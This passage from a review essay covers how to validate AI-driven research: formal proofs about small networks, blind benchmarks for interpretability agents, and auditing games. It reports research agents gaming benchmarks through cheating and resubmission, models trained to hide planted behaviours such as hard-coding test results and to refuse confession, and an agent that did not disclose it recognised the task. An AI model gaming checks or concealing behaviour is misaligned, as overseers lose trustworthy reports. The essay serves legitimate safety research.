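The team also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about the same, so at least on these problems people could leave the choice of method to the agents.

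Better scores may not mean better behaviour in real use, and some failures have no benchmark. The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The retraining closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time the agent was optimising the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

### Three conditions for fast delegation

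These cases suggest three conditions for delegating work quickly without accepting many errors. The check should take less effort than the work, be independent of whatever produced the work, and test the claim people will use.

| | Costs less than the work? | Independent of the producer? | Tests the claim people use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the statement is faithful |
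| AlphaEvolve's objects | Yes | Mostly, apart from loopholes | Yes for the object, no for a general formula |
| Automated alignment researchers | Yes | Partly | Partly, through benchmarks |
| AlphaFold predictions | No for an experiment, yes for a confidence score | Yes for an experiment, no for a confidence score | Mostly, for single proteins |
| A-Lab materials | Yes | No | Not for novelty or atomic arrangement |
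| Machine review of papers | Yes | Partly | Not if the reviewer reads only the text |

An easy check is not enough. Machine reviews of papers and the A-Lab's X-ray scans take far less effort than the work they check, but both let many doubtful claims through.

AlphaFold is the opposite kind of counterexample to the first condition. Confirming a prediction by experiment takes far longer than making it, yet biologists rely on unconfirmed predictions, mostly with good results, because CASP has tested the method blind. The condition therefore has to count the effort of checking per result used. Even a laborious blind test adds very little work per prediction when it is spread over 214 million of them. This works only as long as new proteins resemble the tested ones.

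Independence matters because checkers that share a producer's blind spots add little. Two checkers that each pass 10% of wrong results will together pass 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they make the same mistakes. With *p* at 10% and the pair passing 90% of right results, 91% of accepted results are right in the first case and 50% in the second. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI agents' mistakes tend to be related because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. It also argues that training for human approval leaves mainly the errors human reviewers are least likely to catch.

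Anthropic's study shows how hard it is to make validation fully independent. The hidden benchmark was independent of the agents, but the monitor that looked for cheating ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. No confirmed case became a reported result, but nobody knows how many cases the monitor missed.

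AlphaFold complicates this condition as well, because it produces its own confidence scores. A model's own scores can validate its predictions if independent researchers have tested those scores, as they have for AlphaFold's pLDDT.

The third condition seems the hardest to meet, and many of the failures come from breaching it. The A-Lab tested whether a pattern fitted a target, but its team then claimed new materials. A vacuous Lean theorem passes the kernel for a similar reason. Whether a check is adequate also depends on how the result is used. AlphaProof's mistranslated problems did little harm as exercises, but they would have been serious errors if anyone had cited them as the original theorems.

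### Is it the subject or the regime?

These conditions may just describe subjects that are easy to check. Google DeepMind notes that people often regard mathematics and computer science as the great exceptions because computers can validate results there. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue that AlphaProof's approach can't extend to science in general. The natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms (quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other), and translating a scientific problem into a formal statement can introduce errors.

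Even where experiments are possible, fields differ in how well they correct themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* contrasts physics, where hypotheses are easy to test and repeated work has exposed many mistakes, with psychology, where this has worked less well. Easy checking can also improve the system that generates the results, as when AlphaProof became good at proofs by practising against the kernel. A field where checking is easy can therefore end up with both a low *d* and a high *p*.

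Much of this objection is right. No change in procedure would have made Adam's yeast grow in an hour, and AlphaEvolve did well partly because a program could score solutions to most of its problems.

However, subject matter doesn't explain differences within a field. The results in OpenAI's October release came from the same model in the same subject. Mathematicians had to check only the statement and definitions of each result that had a complete Lean proof, but someone had to read the whole argument for the others. In machine learning, Anthropic's evaluator scored about 150 methods for a single failure within two days, whereas conference reviewers judge similar experiments from a written description. Protein structures were no easier to determine after CASP began, but developers could no longer tune their methods to the answers. The A-Lab's software could have compared several explanations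 for each X-ray pattern without a faster furnace.

These comparisons are all imperfect. OpenAI may have had Lean proofs mainly for the results that were easiest to formalize, and a benchmark score measures something narrower than a conference review does. Nobody has randomly assigned similar results to different kinds of validation. Still, the subject seems to limit how little effort a good check can take, and many fields are some way from that limit.

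Ma proposes a way to bring fields without a formal checker closer to having one. Authors would supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a graph that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. At present each reader has to reconstruct these links from the prose. If a blueprint took the author ten hours and saved each reader one, it would save time overall once the paper had more than ten readers. The blueprint is only a prototype so far, and people would have to judge novelty and importance themselves. A machine could also fill a blueprint with plausible links that don't hold, so readers would still have to check them, but they could check one link at a time.

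## How far formal proof reaches inside neural networks

Researchers have formally proved very few interpretability claims, mostly because the claims aren't precise enough to prove. Neural networks themselves seem well suited to proof checkers. Anyone with the file can read a network's weights, and its output follows from them by arithmetic, so in this respect it is closer to a mathematical object than to a yeast cell.

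### Turning "copies the name" into a statement

Before a proof checker could help verify the claim that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the right name, someone would have to replace "copies the name" with a formula.

The copying test from the 2022 study of this circuit suggests a condition to check. For every name on a given list, if the head attends only to that name, its output must rank the name among the top five words. A computer can check this by trying every name, so no proof is needed. But a head that can copy names would pass even if it never attended to any.

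Another version requires the head's largest attention weight to fall on the name that appears only once in the sentence. A third requires that replacing the head with a short name-copying program change the model's preference by no more than some tolerance. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and interpretability researchers have not agreed on which one the phrase means. Mathematicians can judge whether a Lean version of the Extreme Value Theorem is faithful because they share a definition of "maximum", but interpretability has no such definition of "copies" or "represents".

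The claim also depends on which inputs it covers. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁷⁰ different texts of 15 tokens. Most are gibberish, and nobody has a formal definition of the rest. A proof therefore has to cover either all of these texts or a set that someone has chosen.

### Proving that a tiny network is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided the problem of vague terms by proving a statement about behaviour and using the interpretation only to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network GPT-2 is), each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. For each network they wanted to prove that

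accuracy over all possible inputs ≥ *b*

for as high a *b* as possible. Both sides are exact, since there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and computes *b*, and a general argument that *b* never exceeds the true accuracy. The team measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The simplest program runs the network on every input. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion) and gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average. It requires no understanding of the network but is infeasible for anything much larger.

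The team then worked out how the networks do the task. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 20, 50, 49, 3, the head therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 50, about 23% to 49 and almost none to the others, so the network outputs 50.

A second proof uses part of this explanation. It splits the network into its separate paths and assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because the order hardly matters. The team also showed that a network of this type is always right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, each made from at most three of the original input's numbers. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and still guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953.

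The shortest proofs use the whole explanation. They group together all the numbers well below the largest one and assume that the worst of them is present. This takes about 2²¹ operations, but the best guaranteed accuracy falls to 0.70, even though the networks are just as accurate as before. Other proofs of about that length guarantee 0.3 or practically nothing.

Explanations that described a network more closely tended to give tighter guarantees for proofs of the same length. The bound can therefore be used to grade the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations in general. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, presents the approach as a way to find out whether interpretability is working. However, the theorem itself doesn't mention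 attending or copying, so someone could accept the proof and still dispute the description of how the network works.

### Why small unexplained errors add up

The short proofs give such loose bounds because they must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation replaces the omitted parts with zero or an average, but a proof has to allow for whatever values would hurt the model's performance most.

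In these networks, a product of four matrices determines how much attention each number gets. One simple pattern in the product is about 600 times stronger than the next. Replacing the product with that pattern causes only a small error, but computing the product is one of the large computations that a short proof tries to avoid. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

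An invented example shows how a proof's error bound can far exceed the typical error. Suppose a step adds up 768 numbers, each off by 0.01 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 0.28. A proof that can't establish the directions must allow for 7.68, which is 28 times as much. If the next step adds up 768 such totals, the worst case becomes 768 times the typical error. The gap would keep growing with each further step of this kind, and GPT-2 small has twelve layers.

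The team suspects that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, a better automated prover wouldn't help, because there would be no short proof to find. They suggest future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors.

### Circuits with guarantees

Other researchers have tried to certify circuits with neural network verifiers. These programs take a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and try either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample.

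Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then has to prove that

‖circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ*

for every input *z* within a small distance of some example. There are infinitely many such inputs, so testing samples can't establish this.

They tested the method on four small image-recognition networks. Circuits found in the usual way, by checking sample images, stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the network. The certified circuits always did, and were only slightly larger. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the certified circuits averaged 19 filters (small pattern detectors), compared with 16 for the usual ones. Finding a certified circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of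 a second for the usual method.

A second guarantee requires the circuit to keep working when the parts outside it take any values that a given region of inputs could produce. Circuits that the team found by setting those parts to zero or to their averages met this standard in 33% to 63% of cases.

Even a perfect match between a circuit and a network may not identify the mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six parts and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines the parts with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and its output always equals *x*₂. The first part computes *x*₂, so it reproduces the network on its own. The second computes *x*₁ and the fourth computes *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, so together they also give *x*₂. The two circuits share no parts, both match the network on every input, and neither works if it loses a part. A verifier could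 certify both, so certifying a circuit does not show that it is the only one for the task.

The circuit a method finds can also depend on the example dataset. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this weakness with randomized smoothing, which bases each decision on many randomly altered versions of the data. This guarantees, at a stated confidence level, that limited edits to the dataset won't change which components the method selects, though it could still consistently select the wrong ones.

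### Guarantees at the size of GPT-2

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied a network the size of GPT-2 small on the narrow task of choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. He also studied a related task with square and curly brackets. The circuits he extracted in the usual way were not reliably exact on new prompts. The quotation-mark circuits got every prompt right in two tests of 256 but missed one in a later test of 512. The bracket circuits missed nine of 256 prompts in the first test and one of 256 in the second. The only exact bracket circuit kept all 144 attention heads, so it explains very little.

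Somani therefore built a circuit that a solver could check. He removed the network's normalization steps, which involve division and square roots, and replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with short programs that determine which tokens each head attends to. He then tuned only those heads' parameters. The final circuit's three connections lead from the input, through the first feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) and one program-controlled head, to the output.

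For 1,280 fixed prompts, the solver proved that the circuit always chooses the right mark and that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice. It also proved that each connection is necessary for some prompts, and that changing any number in the final internal list by up to 0.01 never flips the answer. The check took 67 seconds.

Somani says that this proves nothing about how the original network closes quotation marks. Before he installed the programs, the network got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right without the two heads that his first circuit relied on, so it had another way to choose the mark. The solver also found an input outside the 1,280 on which the circuit fails. For a fixed list of prompts, running the circuit on each one would show that it picks the right mark, so the solver adds most on the last property, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

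Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for existing models, mainly GPT-2. They took a model's activations for a sentence and for versions of it with synonyms, and considered the whole region between them. For each layer, a verifier computed an upper bound on the SAE's error in any of the 768 activation values anywhere in that region. The bound was below 1 at the first layer and much larger at later ones. Deliberate attacks also found large errors at the later layers, so the large bounds weren't just overestimates.

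Retraining the layer 6 SAE with the verifier in the training loop cut the certified error by about 90%. Still, of the 20 most active features, the verifier could guarantee only two or three would stay in the top 20. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

The region is only a stand-in for "sentences with the same meaning". It contains points that match no sentence and leaves out most ways of rephrasing one. The guarantee also applies to only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff hope to chain the layers together, but at layer 6 the region they can handle is still about five times too small. The bound doesn't cover the features' labels, so an accurate SAE could still have misleading labels.

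| | Network | Guarantee | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One layer, one head | Accuracy of at least *b* | All 16.8 million |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image networks | Circuit stays within *δ* of the network | Every image close to the chosen examples |
| Somani | GPT-2 size, modified | Right choice between two quotation marks | 1,280 prompts |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2, one layer at a time | SAE error of at most *δ* | A region around each sentence |

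The networks are much larger than in 2024, but only the smallest ones have a guarantee that covers every possible input.

### Better provers or better statements

This record could mean that formal checking will reach larger models as the tools improve. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers gives this some support. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, a newcomer whose developers built it by prompting AI models, came second with 3,108 and no recorded errors. If AI can already write competitive verifiers, progress could be quick.

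But most of the competition's problems test something simple, such as whether a network classifies an image the same way when every pixel changes slightly. The competition did include an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of its problems changed only a single pixel. The vision transformers had about 70,000 parameters, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small.

Computing time is also a serious limit. Before the competition, the leading verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds each. Widening one of the networks raised its share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%.

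These verifiers also provide less assurance than Lean's kernel. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having the tools produce proofs when they report that no counterexample exists.

The other reading is that the main obstacle is stating exactly what to prove, which a better prover doesn't do. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) shows what is possible when exact statements are available. It reports theorems from automated research about what a one-layer attention network can compute. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, and a Lean expert checked that the statements meant what the researchers intended. This is the same division of labour as in mathematics, and it works here because the theorems are about an architecture,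 not about what any trained network has learned.

The second reading seems stronger for most interpretability claims. In each case in the table, researchers replaced the interpretive term with something measurable, such as accuracy or the difference between two outputs. A faster verifier would let them do this for larger networks, but it wouldn't settle which of two matching circuits is the mechanism, or whether 1,280 prompts represent how people use quotation marks. Language models have become good at translating textbook theorems into Lean, but those theorems already have agreed meanings. A model could easily write twenty formal versions of "copies the name", and people would still have to decide which one matters for their purpose.

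The first reading is more convincing for claims about agreement, such as whether a circuit or a proposed algorithm matches a network on a stated set of inputs. A solver can be useful here even at a small scale, because a single counterexample refutes the claim. In another of Somani's experiments, a short program that was supposed to explain a quotation-mark circuit agreed with it on every example in the dataset, but the solver refuted the explanation with a three-token input: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark.

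## Testing interpretability agents on answers they cannot know

A solver can refute an explanation only after someone has turned it into a formula, and interpretability agents write their explanations in English. We therefore need another way to measure how often the agents are right before delegating this work to them. Structural biologists measured AlphaFold's accuracy through CASP's blind tests. A similar test for interpretability would need true answers that the agents can't know, enough problems to give a stable error rate, and scorers with no stake in the result.

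No laboratory instrument reveals what an attention head does, so researchers first tested agents on circuits that others had already published explanations of, as the nearest substitute for hidden answers.

### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues ran their agent on six such circuits. Two of them copy names, one in GPT-2 small and one in a similar model, Pythia-160M. The others complete a range of years, finish an acronym, recall the colour of an object, and track which object is in which box. The smallest has eight components and the largest, in LLaMA-7B, has 64.

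Once the agent had described every component, Claude sorted the components into groups with similar descriptions. GPT-5 then compared each description with the published ones for that circuit and picked the closest. The agent got a point if this was the description that the human researchers had given that component. The team also compared these groups with the published groups without a judge.

As a baseline, the team gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results for each component and had it write a description in one pass. The agent and the baseline both came fairly close to the published explanations, but neither matched them consistently. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total but did not consistently beat the baseline.

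The test could hardly have measured the value of the extra experiments, which may have been small. For head 9.9, the agent tried sentences about companies and clients as well as people, and concluded that the head responds only to human names. That is more specific than the published description, but the added detail would not have changed the score whether it was right or wrong. Lucky matches are also likely when there are only a few descriptions to choose from. The year circuit has just two, one for its attention heads and one for its feed-forward blocks, so knowing the type of component is nearly enough to get the answer.

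### Wrong answers and memorized answers

Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the team checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is probably far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but an agent could have lost a point for describing the head more accurately.

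The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. Its largest group of attention heads supposedly fetches the correct object. In 500 examples, one of these heads attended most strongly to that object 90% of the time, and another did so 2% of the time.

The more serious problem was that the models already knew much of the answer. The team asked Claude Opus 4.1, without tools or web access, what it knew about the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. The model listed heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the Name Movers and gave the numbers and functions of most of the others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled much of the circuit, though it left out head 10.0.

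Nobody would have noticed this from the agent's reports. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly used its own wording, and still got some components wrong. When the team asked about the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it had no specific information, then guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Researchers have explained only a few behaviours in this much detail, and a model trained on a broad literature can often guess how a network might produce them.

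### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out whether Claude was reasoning from the experiments or reciting, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before Claude saw them. For each result they made a scrambled copy, for example by shuffling the logit lens's probabilities among the words. Claude then received the mixture

(1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × scrambled result.

The evidence is intact at *α* = 0 and entirely scrambled at *α* = 1. A system that only recites memorized answers should score about the same at every level.

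Both systems held up well until *α* passed 0.7, then got much worse, so they were using the evidence and not relying on memory alone. The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or picked out the real result despite the noise. For example, if the real result gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, "Mary" still gets at least 0.36 at *α* = 0.6. The scrambled copy gives some other word about 0.54, but that word changes from sentence to sentence, while the correct name keeps turning up.

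### Scoring without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues then tried a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change what the model does. One part of a head's weights determines which tokens it attends to, and the other determines what it writes. The team swapped each part separately between two heads and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The distance between the heads is the average of the two measurements over 40 examples.

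A good grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

which runs from −1 to 1, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. The year circuit drops out because its heads all belong to one published group.

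| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name copying, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping in every case and mostly scored below the human researchers. The agent did better than the one-shot system on the two name-copying circuits and slightly worse on the rest. Its scores typically varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the table doesn't show which system is better.

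The score seems to measure something real. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, groupings with higher scores agreed more with the published one (a rank correlation of 0.74), though in Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03. But the score doesn't depend on the descriptions, so an agent that grouped the three Name Movers together and labelled them "verb detectors" would get full credit. The team presents the method as a proof of concept.

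### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can also create the hidden answers themselves. An early benchmark, FIND (2023), did this with functions instead of networks. According to Khan and colleagues, it tests how well a system can describe a black-box function, but it doesn't cover circuits.

For circuits, researchers write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer's weights, so the program determines what each component does. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench (2025) trains a more natural-looking network to carry out the same program with the same components, and penalizes any contribution from the other components.

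Khan and colleagues took their 84 test networks from this collection, leaving out the two that copy names. At best, their agent assigned 79% of components to the right category. Always choosing the most common of the five categories, which covers 72 of the 163 components, would score 44%. The written descriptions were weaker, with the best model averaging 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means partially correct and 1 means correct.

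In this test, agents can also often guess a network's overall task from the example inputs and outputs they are given. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task in 77% of cases, as often as their own agent did. But it intervened on only 15 of the 31 networks, and in four cases it never loaded the network. A test of whether an agent can explain a mechanism should therefore score its account of the components, whose roles are harder to guess from inputs and outputs.

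### Features that experts chose

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents blind on an ordinary trained model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find which of the 131,072 features in a sparse autoencoder best represents it. The agent writes its own test texts, sees which features they activate, and submits one feature. It does not see the feature that experts chose or the texts used for scoring.

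Each submission gets three scores. The rank score compares how prominently the two features respond to texts about the concept. If *r* is the submitted feature's average rank in the dictionary and *e* the expert feature's, the score is

100 × 2*e* / (*r* + *e*),

so an agent whose feature ranks 15th where the experts' ranks 5th gets 50. The selectivity score measures how well the feature separates texts in Portuguese from similar ones, such as English texts about Portuguese. For the steering score, the evaluator adds the feature's direction to the model's activity, and a language model judges how far the output moves towards the concept.

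Across 20 concepts and ten agents, Kimi K3 had the best average, 65.8, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 less than a point behind. The expert features averaged 85.6. The top agent nearly matched the experts on selectivity (92.9 against 98.9), but the best steering score among the agents was 31.5, against the experts' 57.8. Agents can evidently find features that respond to a concept, but those features influence what the model writes much less than the expert features do. Tan and colleagues also found that agents designed sensible comparisons but often misread the measurements.

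The experts' choice is a strong reference, but it doesn't provide a true answer the way a compiled program does. Some of the expert features also come from public presets that a model might have seen. The evaluator set the steering strength differently for the experts' features, which could explain some of the gap. The benchmark is more neutral than most, since Tan and colleagues compared models from several companies, while Haklay's team and Khan's team each tested an agent they had built themselves.

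### Models that hide a behaviour

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four human teams. The model exploited known biases in the systems that scored its answers during training, and it concealed this. Three teams found this hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replica of the model for others to practise on.

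People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that starts afresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One behaviour is favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is passing impossible programming tests by hard-coding the expected results. They planted each behaviour in separate copies of the model, training one on conversations that demonstrate it and another on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

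The agent investigates a target model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language model judges any of them right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a second model write many opening passages for the target to continue. Among the tools that use the network's internals, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens made little difference overall. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models falsely claimed to do things, which gave the agent false leads.

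Sparse autoencoders did help in individual cases. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, likewise reports that current mechanistic tools don't clearly help interpretability agents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, however, reports substantial improvements from comparing the suspect model with a reference model when the suspect model was trained on documents. On the models trained on conversations, the method stayed close to the baseline.

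These benchmarks also become less blind over time, because the models or answers for several of them are public and future agents may have seen them in training. CASP avoids this by using new proteins in each round. An interpretability CASP could do the same fairly easily, since its organisers can always write new programs or plant new behaviours and keep them private until the agents have submitted their answers.

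### Are planted mechanisms easier to find?

A planted mechanism may be simpler or easier to spot than one that arises in ordinary training, in which case the success rate on planted mechanisms would overestimate the success rate on natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the gains from tools carry over to natural behaviours.

There is good evidence that the way a behaviour is planted affects whether an agent finds it. AuditBench tested its agent on the same 14 behaviours, planted in different ways. Averaged over tools, the agent found 51.3% of those planted with documents and the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of those planted with conversations and the stronger training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the training method strongly affects how interpretable model organisms (models with planted behaviours) are. Sheshadri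 and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, which may make their models easier to audit than naturally misaligned ones.

Rankings may not carry over from planted to natural circuits either. In Khan's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best descriptions of the planted circuits. On the one natural circuit, in Llama-3-8B, it got one of ten components right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight. Gemini often treated a sign of the answer inside a component as proof that the component helped produce the answer. The reversal is large, though it rests on only ten components.

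*Pando* (2026) offers a partial defence. In its benchmark, models learn a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. *Pando* argues that a tool that fails even in this simple setting is unlikely to succeed on real models, so negative results are informative even if positive ones aren't.

Planting a rule can make it harder to detect as well as easier, so that argument is not convincing. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of Pando's models and found that training had lowered their scores on a test of chat quality to 86% of the original model's. Planting the same rules with a gentler method avoided most of the damage. The models that recovered the most general ability also tended to show the largest improvements in how well the logit lens revealed the rule. Across 19 models from the Lottery study,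 the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

These are correlations, and the effect seems strongest for the logit lens. Still, a tool may fail on a planted case because planting the behaviour damaged the model. Planted tests therefore seem more useful for comparing agents on the same models than for predicting how often an agent will be right about a natural model. Organisers could improve the tests by planting each behaviour in several ways and reporting the damage to the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace also suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones, which undoes some of the damage but may weaken the planted behaviour.

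### Can the agents tell when they are right?

Biologists can use AlphaFold predictions without checking each one, partly because independent tests have shown how well its pLDDT scores predict accuracy. An agent's explanations would be much more useful with a similarly tested confidence score, but none of the scores described above depends on how sure the agent was. AuditBench counts an agent's ten guesses equally, and Khan's agent decides only whether the evidence supports each hypothesis. Models that left fewer hypotheses unresolved tended to explain circuits better, but a user would need to know whether the unresolved components are the ones the agent gets wrong.

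Networks with known circuits make calibration fairly simple to measure. The agent would state a probability that each of its answers is right, and the organisers would compare these with the results. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

Suppose an agent is right about 79 of 100 components. If it states 79% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.17, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to recheck. Now suppose it states 95% for 60 components, of which 57 are right, and 55% for the other 40, of which 22 are right. It is still right 79 times and still calibrated, but it scores 0.13, and a user can accept the 60 and concentrate on rechecking the other 40.

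The existing benchmarks are too small to check an agent's confidence scores precisely. If an agent gave 33 of Khan's 163 components a confidence of 80%, and that confidence was accurate, its share of right answers could still fall anywhere from about 66% to 94% by chance. Narrowing that range to three points either side of 80% would take nearly 700 components at each confidence level. Researchers could generate that many, but the networks would probably still perform tasks like counting and sorting. Corrections to AlphaFold's ipTM scores stopped working on a different kind of complex, and a confidence scale fitted to small planted circuits could similarly fail on a large language model.

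For natural networks, an agent could instead predict the result of an experiment nobody has run. For example, it could give the probability that removing a certain attention head will cut accuracy on new sentences by at least ten points. No agent can have memorized the result, and checking it takes one ablation. This would measure calibration on the kind of network people care about, although an agent can predict an ablation correctly and still be wrong about what the head does.

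## Null controls and interventions for interpretability claims

The predicted compounds fitted the A-Lab's X-ray patterns, but known disordered materials often fitted them just as well. In those cases, the fit was not evidence of a new compound. An ablation can have the same problem. If an explanation of an attention head and its closest rival predict the same drop in accuracy, observing that drop doesn't favour either one.

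The earlier formula for the share of accepted results that are right also shows how much a correct prediction supports a claim. In an invented example, a claim and its rival start out equally likely, and the observed result has a 95% probability if the claim is true. The claim's probability rises from 50% to only 51% if the result has a 90% probability under the rival, but to 95% if the result has a 5% probability under the rival.

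### A model of nothing

The easiest rival to beat should be an empty candidate, but some standard tests can't reject even that. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* first shows this with models of physical systems. Physicists often replace a complicated system with a few variables, and one test of such a reduction is closure, which requires the variables to predict their own future without the full system. The study's fake reduction turns every state into zero:

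*Q*(*x*) = 0.

An empty model that always predicts the next value will be zero passed the closure test with no error on 124 of 129 chaotic systems from a public benchmark. The other five were numerical failures, in which the software hit an undefined value. More data would not help the test reject this model, because zero stays predictable over any length of time.

The study therefore added a second test, which checked how well the reduced variables could reconstruct measurable quantities chosen in advance. The empty model failed this test on all 129 chaotic systems. On 24 constructed systems with known reductions, the closure test alone accepted 47 of 72 fakes, while the two tests together accepted all 24 correct reductions and no fakes. However, no genuine reduction passed both tests on the chaotic systems, so the evidence that together they recognise good candidates comes only from constructed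 cases.

Closure is a descriptive test, which measures a property of the candidate itself. The reconstruction is a consequence test, which checks something that should follow if the candidate is what it claims to be. The study defines three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberate fakes that the descriptive test accepts.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known good candidates that it accepts.
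- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the fakes, that the consequence test also supports.

The null acceptance rate estimates *d* in the earlier formula, the rate at which wrong results pass, and the positive acceptance rate estimates *r*. Both depend on which fakes and which good candidates the researchers chose. The consequence agreement rate comes closest to the share of accepted results that are right, but it is too low if the consequence test misses real effects.

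### A similarity score that ignores the claim

Researchers sometimes claim that a layer of one network corresponds to a layer of another, meaning that some map turns activity in the first into activity in the second. The study fitted such maps between Pythia language models of different sizes. A map passed the descriptive test if it predicted the second network's activity on new text with an *R*² above 0.5, and a pair of layers passed if their similarity score was above 0.5.

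The score was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which researchers use widely to compare networks. If *X* and *Y* are the two layers' activity on the same text, with averages subtracted, CKA is

‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

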